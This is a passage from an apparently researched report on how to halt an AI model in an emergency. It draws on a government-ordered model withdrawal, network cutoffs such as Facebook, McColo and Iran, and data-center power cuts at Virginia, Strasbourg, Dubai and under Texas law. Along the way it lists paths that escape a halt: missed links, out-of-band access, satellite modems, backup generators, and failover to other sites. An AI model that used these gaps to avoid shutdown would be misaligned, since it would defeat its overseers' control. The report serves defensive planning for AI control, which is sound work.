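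| Period on June 12 (Eastern time) | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 to 5:21 p.m. | 4 h 21 min | Anthropic had a spoken demand but no written order, and the models stayed in service |
| 5:21 to 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic had the directive; how it divided the time between talks and preparation is unknown |
| 8:50 to 9:59 p.m. | 1 h 9 min | Anthropic had announced the suspension, but Willison could still use Fable 5 until the end |

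Nearly nine hours passed between the government's call and Willison's first error, and people spent about half of that time disputing an oral demand. The technical work took at most the remaining 4 hours and 38 minutes. It may have taken far less, because Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff kept talking to officials after learning that the government would impose the rules, and they may still have been arguing. The 69 minutes after the announcement are the closest thing to a measured execution time, but that figure is uncertain because Anthropic may have chosen the moment of the cutoff in advance and Willison tested only his own access.

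The partner clouds ended access at Anthropic's request. At 9:26 p.m., while Willison's test was still getting replies, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice, which doesn't include when the last AWS customer lost access. According to AWS (2026), it offered Fable 5 through both Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS, so removing the model from Bedrock alone would have left it available on the other.

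Less is known about the other partners. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all its Copilot coding products the same day (GitHub, 2026). The main evidence for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry is Anthropic's promise on June 30 to restore access there as quickly as possible, which implies that access had ended but doesn't show when. The partners moved much faster than in an ordinary retirement. AWS's documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, set the model's end of life no earlier than June 2027, after a notice period of at least six months.

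Other companies that had built Fable 5 into their products learned of the withdrawal from announcements or errors. The note-taking company Notion had disabled the model by 11:04 p.m. and moved the affected agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). At GitLab, which hosts software projects, requests for Fable 5 kept failing until engineers removed it from the company's gateway, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Some developers found that their automated work had stopped partway through a task, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*.

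Notion's substitution let its customers keep working, and it did no harm in this case because the directive concerned two particular models. In an emergency caused by an agent's actions, the same substitution could keep the agent running, so operators would have to stop the agent separately.

None of these accounts shows what happened on the servers, since the error Willison received confirms only the first of the six steps. Anthropic may have ended the instances and given their chips to other models, or it may have left the instances loaded. The directive restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic could comply without ending all inference.

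The models' return proves that the weights survived. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day. Bedrock then listed the model in five regions, up from two before the withdrawal, so a second withdrawal would have had to cover more regions.

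## Cutting the network connection

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the partner clouds had working software and staff willing to act. If either is missing, responders can disconnect the machines from the network instead. A disconnected instance can't receive requests, send answers or act on other computers until someone restores the connection. But its weights stay loaded on the chips, and it can finish any work it already has.

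Cutting the network connection is often enough to stop an AI from affecting the outside world. A model that serves the public can't help or harm its users once their requests stop arriving. Agents usually depend on the network even more, since cutting the link between a model and an agent's sandbox stops the agent, even though the model and the sandbox both keep running. Disconnecting the machines also leaves their memory intact for investigators, and responders can reconnect them if the alarm was false.

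Disconnection is not enough to halt a model that controls equipment in the same building, or one whose agents have already left programs running elsewhere. A program that relies on the disconnected model for its decisions stops being useful, unless it can switch to another model. In that case it may carry on, as Notion's agents did when Fable 5 became unavailable.

Cutting the connections between machines does halt an AI instance that is spread across them, because the machines have to exchange partial results for every word it writes. Disconnecting the building from the internet leaves these internal connections working.

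### Where to make the cut

Responders can cut a connection at the server, at the edge of the country or at several points in between. Cuts farther from the server usually affect more bystanders.

| Place | Who controls it | Who must act for a complete cut | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's network rules | The customer renting the machine, and the cloud provider | Either of them, in every cloud that runs the model | Traffic to machines missing from the list; on some systems, connections that are already open |
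| Building's routers | The data center operator, or each tenant in a shared building | Everyone with routers serving the model's machines | Private links and management lines that bypass the routers |
| Fiber and transit | Network carriers | Every carrier serving the site | Traffic through a carrier nobody listed, or one hired after the cut |
| Internet exchanges | Exchange operators | Every exchange the site's network uses, and its carriers too | Traffic over transit and private links |
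| National gateways | A state company in some countries, many cable owners in others | Every gateway operator | Domestic traffic, satellite links, networks connected through other countries |

Network rules are the most precise option. They list the connections a machine may make, and a cloud provider normally enforces them outside the rented machine, where programs on the machine can't change them. OpenAI's block on outbound access from its research environment is one example. But changing the rules requires a working control plane, so an outage like the one at AWS could block or delay the change.

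Transit companies sell access to the rest of the internet. A small hosting company may buy from only two of them, and those two can disconnect it without its consent. Large cloud companies own long-distance fiber and exchange traffic directly with many other networks, so outsiders would have to persuade many companies to cut one off. After the US carriers Cogent and Lumen cut connections to Russian networks in 2022, the Internet Society (2022) pointed out that such cuts leave the targeted networks with fewer paths to the rest of the internet. Other carriers can still connect them. Whether a government may compel all the carriers to act is a legal question.

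At an internet exchange, many networks plug into shared equipment to trade traffic. The exchange operator can switch off one network's port, but that network's other connections keep working. A government can have a larger effect by ordering the companies that serve users to cut off access. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access. Domestic traffic at the country's exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

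Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. At any of the outer points, engineers can cut the connection by withdrawing a network's announcements, which leaves other networks without a route for traffic to it. Or they can leave the announcements in place and discard the traffic when it arrives, which makes it easier to let selected connections through.

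### Why one missed path matters

Suppose a model runs in 20 regions, each with four outside connections, and every connection has a 99 percent chance of being down within an hour of the order. If failures are independent, the chance that all 80 are down is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. For this reason, Colgan and colleagues treat any missed path as a failure, although the consequences depend on how much data the path can carry.

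Sending text takes very little network capacity. A model writing 100 words a second produces roughly 600 bytes per second, so a connection of one megabit per second, slow even for a home, could carry about 200 such streams. A cut that removes 99.9 percent of a data center's traffic may therefore leave an agent with all the capacity it needs. Copying Kimi K3's weights over the same one-megabit connection, however, would take about 145 days. An incomplete cut can keep a large model's weights from being copied out in time, even if it doesn't stop the model from communicating.

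Private links between data centers are easy to miss. If responders cut a site's connections to its internet carriers but leave the company's own fiber in place, traffic can travel to another site and reach the internet from there. They have to cut the private links too, or isolate all the connected sites together. A satellite terminal or cellular modem can also connect the site without using its carriers. Responders have to find and unplug the device or get the service provider to disable it.

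Operators also build out-of-band access, a separate route that lets staff reach machines when the main network is down. It often uses a line from another carrier and connects to small management computers inside the servers and routers. These keep working when a server's main software has crashed, and staff can use them to switch the server off.

During a halt, responders need this route to end the instances after they cut the main network, but anyone else who can use it can get around the cut. It is safest to give the route separate credentials, accept connections only from a few responders' machines, and block all traffic to it from the machines running the model. OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, so keeping the route's credentials out of the model's reach is a practical concern.

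### Facebook disconnects itself

On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally cut off all its data centers at once. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centers. According to Facebook (2021), the command took down every backbone connection. A bug stopped an auditing program from blocking the command, as it was designed to do.

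Facebook's servers were still on, including its domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook had set the DNS servers at each location to withdraw their BGP announcements if they lost contact with the data centers, on the assumption that the fault was local. This time every location lost contact, so they all withdrew their announcements at once. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* said that, from outside, it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers.

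Facebook's engineers could not get in remotely either. The normal route ran over the failed network, many of their diagnostic tools needed the DNS, and the out-of-band network was also down. Facebook didn't explain why the out-of-band network failed. In a discussion among network engineers the next day, Metz (*FB Outage AAR I*, 2021) guessed that staff had no list of that network's numerical addresses and expected to look them up in the DNS. If so, a list kept outside the company's network would have helped.

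Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers, where its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to alter even with physical access. An expert quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* speculated that door badges also stopped working because they relied on the same network, though Facebook's account doesn't mention this. The outage lasted about six hours and affected some 3 billion users, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*.

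For much of that time, Facebook could not have stopped a program on those servers remotely. An operator who cut off a misbehaving model in the same way would have isolated it effectively, but would then have had to send people to each site to shut it down. It would be better to test the out-of-band route before cutting the connection, or to have staff waiting at the machines.

Power use at individual data centers reportedly dropped by tens of megawatts, presumably because servers without requests had less work. A model that only answers users would also go idle. But an agent with a long task and all its files on local machines could keep using its chips, so a drop in power use after a disconnection doesn't prove that inference has ended.

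Once the engineers restored the backbone, the data centers reconnected. Facebook brought its services back gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have crashed software or strained the electrical systems. It had practiced taking whole regions offline, which helped with the restart, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. AI instances halted by cutting the network could also reconnect quickly. They are still loaded and ready to work, so the operator should end them before anyone repairs the network.

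### Two carriers disconnect McColo

Facebook controlled the network it cut, but internet providers can also disconnect a company that has not agreed to stop. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals who used them to control botnets, which are large groups of infected computers that take instructions from a central server. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that The Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and that both withdrew service on November 11, 2008.

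When six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, spam fell around the world within hours. The infected computers were still running and online, but they had no instructions. Isolating the only site that runs a model would likewise disable every agent program that depends on that model, without anyone having to find the programs.

Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent, according to *Another one bytes the dust* by the anti-spam organization Spamhaus, which itself saw a drop of about 60 percent. The email security company IronPort measured a 41 percent drop at first, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. Much of the difference arose because some companies counted only the messages left after filtering. They saw a smaller change because their filters had already been blocking most botnet spam.

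Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers shows how much the cut could reduce one kind of spam, messages addressed to people who didn't exist. The provider rejected as many as 900,000 of these on some days before the cut and about 50,000 a day afterward.

McColo's servers kept running after the cut, so it needed only a new connection to get back online. It bought one four days later, on November 15, through a reseller that linked it to the network of the European carrier Telia. Spamhaus assumed that the reseller had not heard about the cut. The botnets sent spam again until Telia canceled the connection a few hours later.

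By then the criminals were moving some control functions to hosts in Russia. On December 6, the network operator Kelly (2008) reported in *McColo and SPAM* that spam was gradually returning but had not reached its old level. The cut had given the defenders some weeks of relief. People isolating an AI model could expect similarly temporary relief if copies of its weights existed elsewhere. They would also have to warn every carrier that might sell the site a new connection, including those with no current link to it.

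### Iran cuts off a country

Governments often order internet shutdowns. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports that rights groups counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Iran's 2026 shutdowns are an unusually good test of a large network cut because the state controls the main gateway and outside researchers measured what connectivity remained.

Nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, and a research institute runs a second, smaller gateway. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the authorities reduced international traffic by about 90 percent during the war with Israel in June 2025. The authorities imposed a much more severe shutdown on January 8, 2026, as protests spread.

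*What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that Iran's internet traffic fell by nearly 90 percent between 16:30 and 17:00 UTC and was effectively zero by 18:45. Iran had an established central control point, and its government had practiced in earlier shutdowns, so an improvised cut involving dozens of private carriers would probably take longer.

The next day, Cloudflare saw less than 0.01 percent of the earlier peak traffic. About 3 percent of Iran's networks still seemed to respond to test messages, though Aceto and colleagues note that some of this could be measurement error. The authorities had also deliberately left some connections open. For isolating a model, the number of reachable machines matters more than traffic volume, since a single reachable machine could be running it.

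A second shutdown began on February 28, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted almost three months. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans of the internet to count Iranian machines visible from abroad. The scans found about 935,000 in early January and 10,000 to 11,000 in late March and early April, roughly 1 percent of the January count.

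Many of the remaining machines belonged to mobile networks, hosting companies and the state's own backbone. Others were reachable because their traffic never went through the gateway. About 98 percent of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, a large Iranian hosting network, ran through locations abroad. Ten of the 15 address blocks belonging to SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video sites, went through the gateway and were subject to the shutdown. The other five used a foreign delivery network and stayed reachable. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say the authorities could not have discarded traffic to those five blocks without disrupting the foreign network's other customers.

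Satellite links also let some Iranians get online during the shutdown. Civil rights groups had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into the country since 2022, and volunteers with terminals gave thousands of people access, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026). The government jammed the signals in January 2026. Some areas lost up to 80 percent of the data, but others had little or no interference. Jamming signals across a whole country was evidently harder than blocking cables at one gateway. At a single data center, it would be much easier to look for a dish on the roof.

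Routing records gave a poor picture of the cut. Iran's networks kept announcing 80 to 88 percent of their older-style (IPv4) addresses throughout both shutdowns, so the country looked online in those records while the gateway discarded the traffic. During a similar shutdown in 2019, Iran withdrew many of its announcements, and the share fell to about 55 percent. Scans could also mislead. The count of visible machines rose sevenfold from early April to mid-May, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at the gateway that was sending false replies.

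The authorities began restoring access on May 26. Traffic that day reached only 40 percent of its earlier peak for the year, according to Cloudflare (2026). Shutdowns on this scale are very expensive. Filterwatch cites an estimate that the January shutdown caused losses of 5 trillion tomans a day, and considers the economic damage one reason the government began to let selected services through.

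A national cut would also do little against a model whose users or targets are in the same country. Iran has a domestic network built to work without the global internet. In January the authorities cut much of that network too, along with mobile and landline telephones, but they began restoring domestic services about a week later, before most international access. Even during the blackout, a messaging service used by hundreds of thousands of people ran on part of the domestic network. A model on an Iranian server could have used the same connections. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a worldwide internet shutdown as an extreme last resort. Such a shutdown would have to deal with local networks like Iran's in every country.

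## Cutting power to a data center

A model can keep computing without a network connection, but not without electricity. When an AI chip loses power, it stops within a fraction of a second and loses the data in its memory. Cutting power doesn't depend on the control plane, so it is still an option when the control plane has failed or nobody trusts it. But companies design data centers to keep the chips running when outside power fails, and a deliberate cut has to overcome the same protections.

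### From the grid to the rack

Electricity usually reaches a large data center through high-voltage transmission lines and a substation, which lowers the voltage. It then passes through the switchgear, large breakers and switches that divide the supply among buildings and connect the generators if the grid fails. The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores energy, usually in batteries, and powers the computers until the generators start. Power distribution units then divide the current among the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers.

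The effect of a cut depends mostly on whether it comes before or after the batteries.

| Place of the cut | What loses its supply | When the computers stop | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or utility substation | One site, or several sites and their neighbors | When the batteries and then the fuel run out | A second line, if there is one; otherwise the UPS, then the generators |
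| Site's main switchgear | The whole site or one building | When the batteries and then the fuel run out | The UPS, then the generators |
| Generators | Nothing, as long as the grid supplies the site | Minutes after the grid supply also ends | The grid, or the batteries for a short time |
| UPS output | All racks that the UPS feeds | Almost at once | A second UPS, if the servers have two feeds |
| Power distribution unit | A group of racks | Almost at once, unless the racks have their own batteries | A unit on the second feed |
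| Rack or server | One rack or one server | Almost at once | Instances on other machines |

The batteries take over so quickly that the computers keep working. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for AWS, describes the sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates in less than a sixtieth of a second, the batteries supply the power, and the generators receive a signal to start.

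A data center's backup batteries can be in central UPS units or in smaller units inside the racks. A central unit typically handles 2 to 5 megawatts and a rack unit 3 to 4 kilowatts, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. A site that draws 100 megawatts would need 20 to 50 central units or at least 25,000 rack units. If the batteries are in the racks, opening a breaker at the distribution unit leaves every rack running until its own battery is empty. A third type of UPS replaces the batteries with a heavy spinning flywheel, which drives a generator for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start.

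Many servers also have two power supplies, each with its own chain of equipment back to the switchgear, so stopping one of these servers requires cutting both feeds. Cuts close to the server are fast and can be precise, but they require an up-to-date wiring diagram and either people in the building or remote access to its equipment. A utility can cut the supply from miles away without any of these, but the batteries are downstream of that cut and can keep the servers running.

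### Emergency power off

Some computer rooms have an emergency power off control, which disconnects the equipment in a room or building from every power source at once, including the UPS and the generators. Its main purpose is to protect people, especially firefighters who might otherwise spray water on live equipment.

The US National Electrical Code requires such a control only in computer rooms that use an optional set of wiring rules, which are more flexible about matters such as cables under a raised floor. In return, designers must provide a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a designated zone of it, and another for the room's own cooling. If the room contains a large UPS, the control must also disconnect the batteries from the equipment. The code lets certain critical facilities omit the remote button if they have an approved shutdown procedure,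 qualified staff always available to meet firefighters, and suitable fire protection. States and cities adopt different versions of the code, so local rules can differ.

Many operators avoid installing an emergency power-off button when the rules allow it, because a mistaken press or wiring fault can cut power to a room even if it has two grid lines, two UPS systems and a row of generators. Operators who do install one often put a cover over it, require two separate actions, or divide the room into zones so that one press shuts down only part of it.

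A sudden loss of power can be very expensive even if it is brief. In May 2017, an engineer disconnected the power at a British Airways data center near London's Heathrow Airport, and the supply then returned in an uncontrolled way that damaged equipment. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers, and the airline's parent company put the cost at about £80 million. Pressing an emergency power-off button by mistake would cut off the computers just as abruptly.

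Unlike a software command, emergency power off also stops copies of an AI model that nobody has listed, provided they run in that room. But it stops every other customer's work there too, and it erases memory that investigators might want. It is also hard to test, because a full test stops the room. An operator can check the wiring piece by piece, but a fault in the control could still go unnoticed for years, as Knight Capital's missing counter did.

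### One broken line in Northern Virginia

Without a control of this kind, authorities might ask the utility to disconnect the site. The site would probably switch to backup power, as data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts did on July 22, 2026, when a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia led them to leave the grid. Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centers in the United States, and the event was the largest of its kind that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had experienced.

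*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) combines PJM's measurements with preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. At 7:56:09 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because of overheating, which Dominion traced to improperly tightened bolts. Protective equipment disconnected the line within two to three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second. It then automatically reconnected the line several times, as utilities normally do in case a fault has cleared, and disconnected it again each time.

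Every attempt disturbed the voltage in the area. At 7:56:33, Dominion recorded the loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand as data centers switched to their own supplies. With much less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose. The high voltage triggered a second wave of transfers, and at 7:57:40 another 1,099 megawatts of demand left the grid.

The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, somewhat more than the official total. PJM's load fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205, while Dominion estimates the transfer at 3,869. PJM also recorded almost the whole drop by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The final investigation may explain these differences, but they don't affect the main finding that thousands of megawatts moved to backup power in less than two minutes.

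PJM says it reduced the output of power plants and brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, thought the data centers were disconnecting too early, because the protective equipment had cleared the fault normally. Dominion's two main clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. Some of the data centers there probably stayed on the grid, which suggests their settings were less sensitive.

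### The 2024 transfer, which lasted for hours

In 2026 the generators had to run for at most half an hour. They had to run for longer after an earlier event in the same area. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on another 230-kilovolt line. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate connection points that lost 2 to 85 megawatts each, spread over 25 to 30 substations.

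Most of that load did not return when the voltage recovered. Some data centers have a control that counts disturbances and switches the site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. According to NERC, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and around 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Batteries alone could not have powered the computers that long, so generators must have supplied nearly all the sites that kept working.

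Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut a weak backstop, citing two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after their grid connection was "severed". They are right, and both events are strong evidence that a utility can't quickly stop an AI by disconnecting the data center. But "severed" is misleading if it refers to the Virginia transfers. NERC found that utility equipment disconnected none of the load in 2024. The data centers' own equipment disconnected it, while the grid was still available to most of them. A site whose generators failed to start could have gone back to the grid, which would be impossible after a deliberate cut. A deliberate cut might therefore stop a few sites with faulty backup power.

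The evidence from these events also doesn't show that every server kept working, or that any of them was running a particular AI model. Grid meters measured how much load left the grid, and the owners told NERC that it had moved to backup systems. Some machines may have crashed or shut down because their cooling stopped. Savalia's description of a facility that computes without interruption is how the equipment is supposed to work, and one failed UPS among dozens would barely change a regional total.

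### What a sudden cut does to the grid

The power generated must match the power used from second to second. When a large load disappears, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. The voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, and switch on reactors, which lower it. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) says that control systems took longer than usual to restore normal conditions.

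A sudden loss of load raises the frequency more on a smaller grid. Virginia belongs to a network that covers most of the eastern half of North America, while Texas runs a smaller, mostly separate grid. Owens lists eight events near one industrial site on the Texas coast in which the load fell by only 400 to 700 megawatts, yet the frequency rose as high as 60.11 hertz. Ireland, whose grid is smaller still, lost 387 megawatts of data center load at once in May 2025.

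Disconnecting one data center is not a major problem for the grid. A 100-megawatt site would have been a tenth of one percent of PJM's demand that morning. But if authorities didn't know which of many sites was running a model and ordered the utility to disconnect all of them at once, the cut could set off further transfers, as the first wave in Virginia did. Disconnecting the sites in stages would do less harm, if the grid operator reduced generation at the same pace. Reconnecting them needs the same care, because a large load that returns all at once causes the opposite imbalance.

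Regulators are writing rules to keep data centers connected to the grid during brief faults. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the requirements for riding through faults until 2027. Ireland's grid operators have proposed letting a site move to backup during a voltage dip, but it must generally restore at least 90 percent of its demand within half a second of the voltage's recovery, according to Owens. Such rules should make accidental transfers to backup power rarer, but sites would keep their batteries and generators, so a site that loses its grid supply completely could still keep running.

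### How long the backup lasts

Consider a site that draws a steady 100 megawatts, including its cooling. To carry the whole site for five minutes, the UPS needs

100 MW × 5/60 h ≈ 8.3 MWh

of stored energy. Five minutes is an assumption, but it leaves ample time for generators to start.

The generators last much longer. Diesel fuel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat per liter, and a large generator turns roughly 40 percent of it into electricity, which gives 4 kilowatt-hours per liter. Both are typical engineering values. For 48 hours, the site needs

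100,000 kW × 48 h ÷ 4 kWh per liter = 1.2 million liters

or 25,000 liters an hour. At 35 percent efficiency, the total would be about 1.37 million liters.

These quantities are large but not unusual for the industry. A record published by Géorisques, the French government's information service on industrial and natural risks, lists 20 generators at a Global Switch data center with a combined thermal capacity of 112 megawatts. Thermal capacity measures the fuel's heat, so at 40 percent efficiency the generators could produce about 45 megawatts of electricity. The 100-megawatt site would need about 45 generators of the same size, plus spares.

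A utility cut that takes effect after 48 hours is far too slow for an emergency halt, because the system in the earlier example needed 10 or 20 hours to start again elsewhere. A tanker that brings 30,000 liters every 72 minutes could also keep the generators running indefinitely, so authorities who relied on a utility cut would have to stop the fuel deliveries too. If people on site can keep the generators from starting, the cut takes effect in minutes, when the batteries run out.

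### Sites with their own power plants

Some data centers don't depend on the grid even in normal operation. A developer that can't get a large grid connection soon enough may build gas turbines or engines next to the data center and use them as its main power supply. Opening the utility's breaker would then perhaps cut off a backup connection, but the plant's operator or the gas supplier would have to stop the main supply. A site can't easily store days' worth of gas as it can diesel, so closing the pipeline could work fairly quickly unless the plant can also burn another fuel.

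Large batteries would also delay a halt. A battery that can supply the 100-megawatt site for four hours holds 400 megawatt-hours, 48 times as much as the five-minute UPS. Operators buy such batteries to smooth the site's demand or to store cheap power.

Developers increasingly plan to build gas plants for data centers. McKibben reports in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* that researchers at the environmental group Urgewald estimate that data centers and AI infrastructure account for roughly 37 percent of the gas plant capacity proposed in the last two years. The United States alone plans 125 gigawatts of new gas capacity. Some of these plants may never be built, and others would sell their power to the public grid, so the 37 percent figure doesn't measure the share of data centers that could run without the grid. But the estimate suggests that authorities can't assume a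 utility supplies the site they want to stop.

### Two fires that forced a shutdown

An emergency halt would require removing every source of power from a working data center, which firefighters have had to do. The best-documented case is the fire at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg, France, on March 10, 2021. BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed the fire in its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

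The fire began at 12:35 a.m. in the battery and UPS rooms of one building, SBG2. Firefighters arrived 24 minutes later and saw electric arcs. They could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off.

| Time | Minutes after the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | 0 | Responders gave the order to cut the site's supply |
| 1:13 | 15 | OVHcloud's staff shut off backup power in SBG2 |
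| 1:28 | 30 | Staff shut off backup power in the other three working buildings |
| 1:50 | 52 | The utility cut the grid supply remotely |
| 2:14 | 76 | SBG2 still had live current |
| About 2:30 | 92 | Investigators' estimate of when the site was electrically safe |
| 3:28 | 150 | The record of the firefighting first reports no current anywhere on the site |

The site had no general cutoff that people could easily reach in a fire. Two 20-kilovolt lines supplied it, and the equipment connecting them was too close to the flames. The utility's crew arrived at 1:27 but could not work there, so the utility disconnected the lines at a substation farther up the network.

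The generators were set to start automatically whenever the grid supply failed, even during a fire, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them before the utility cut the grid supply. That left the batteries. Nobody knew precisely how long they would run, and the utility estimated about 20 minutes after the other sources were off. The live current at 2:14, 24 minutes after the grid cut, roughly fits that estimate.

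The investigators treat the delay of an hour and a half or more as a failure of preparation. They recommended that OVHcloud write emergency procedures for making the electrical installation safe and practice them in exercises. A planned halt with no fire could go much faster, because staff could walk up to the switchgear. They would still have to keep the generators from starting before they cut the grid supply, because otherwise the generators would keep the model running. Then they would have to disconnect the batteries or wait for them to run down.

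Collateral damage in Strasbourg was also extensive, although the fire, rather than the power cut, caused much of it. About 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point.

Five years later, responders in the United Arab Emirates also had to shut off generators. On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects struck an AWS data center at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. According to AWS's status notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators". That removed both the grid supply and the main backup, but the notice doesn't mention the UPS batteries or how long the work took. AWS published the update at 9:41 p.m., according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The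 company was still waiting for permission to restore power more than five hours after the impact, so a power cut on site can evidently last until the people in charge of the site allow it to end.

AWS later confirmed that drones had hit its facilities. In updates quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, AWS said that two of the three zones in its UAE region were significantly impaired and that one facility in Bahrain was affected. AWS reported disrupted power delivery at the other damaged sites, but the damage itself could have caused this, so only the first site is a clear case of a deliberate power cut.

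The third UAE zone kept operating, although some of its services suffered because they relied on the other two. The disruption stayed local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had spread around the world (Fortune, 2026). AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, which was sensible for a bank or a hospital. During an AI halt, following the same advice could restart the model elsewhere.

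### What Texas can disconnect

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to disconnect data centers from the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in May 2025, is meant to prevent blackouts and doesn't mention stopping AI. Whether officials could lawfully use it to stop AI is a separate question.

The law applies to the part of the state served by ERCOT, the grid operator for about 90 percent of the state's power demand. Utilities must have a protocol for reducing the load of customers connected at transmission voltage during "firm load shed", the forced outages that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand. They must install any equipment the protocol needs before connecting a customer. The law doesn't specify a remotely operated breaker, so a utility could in principle use another method. Utilities must also coordinate with the customer as far as feasible.

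These requirements cover only loads connected after December 31, 2025, so they exclude older data centers. They also exempt certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. ERCOT (2025) had already observed up to 3,352 megawatts of simultaneous demand from its approved large loads, more than 90 percent of them data centers and cryptocurrency miners.

The law does not cover turning off backup power, and another of its provisions relies on that power. Customers of at least 75 megawatts must tell the utility about backup generators that can serve at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options, it may have the utility require customers with such generators to either run them or reduce their load. Both choices help the grid equally. A data center can comply fully by starting its diesel generators, which keeps every model in it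 running.

The law also creates a voluntary service that pays large customers to cut their demand in emergencies. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice, so the service is too slow to stop a dangerous system.

Stricter terms can apply to a large load that shares a site with an existing power plant. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer* implements that part of the law, and the commission may require the customer to reduce its load during certain events. Utility Dive reports that the commission's July 23, 2026 order in a case involving a wind project requires the full load to be removed within 30 minutes, by a physical breaker if necessary. This is close to the kind of deadline an AI halt would need. But the commission wanted to free the plant's output for the grid, so a site that kept running on separate diesel generators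 would presumably still serve that aim.

Texas also approved rules in July 2026 that require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. Those that trip offline could face an order to disconnect from the grid, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Such an order would pressure the owner financially, since running on diesel for weeks is expensive, but it would not stop the computers that day. The utility has no breaker to open at sites without a grid connection, which generally fall outside ERCOT's process for connecting large loads, according to Utility Dive.

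## Legal orders to stop, and the time they take

Every means of stopping a model belongs to somebody, and the halt fails if the owner refuses, hesitates or has no legal right to act. Texas utilities must be able to disconnect new large sites during a power shortage, but that doesn't entitle anyone to disconnect a customer because of what its AI is doing. A utility that did so on its own judgment would risk a lawsuit. A data center operator that stopped a model might break its contracts with other tenants.

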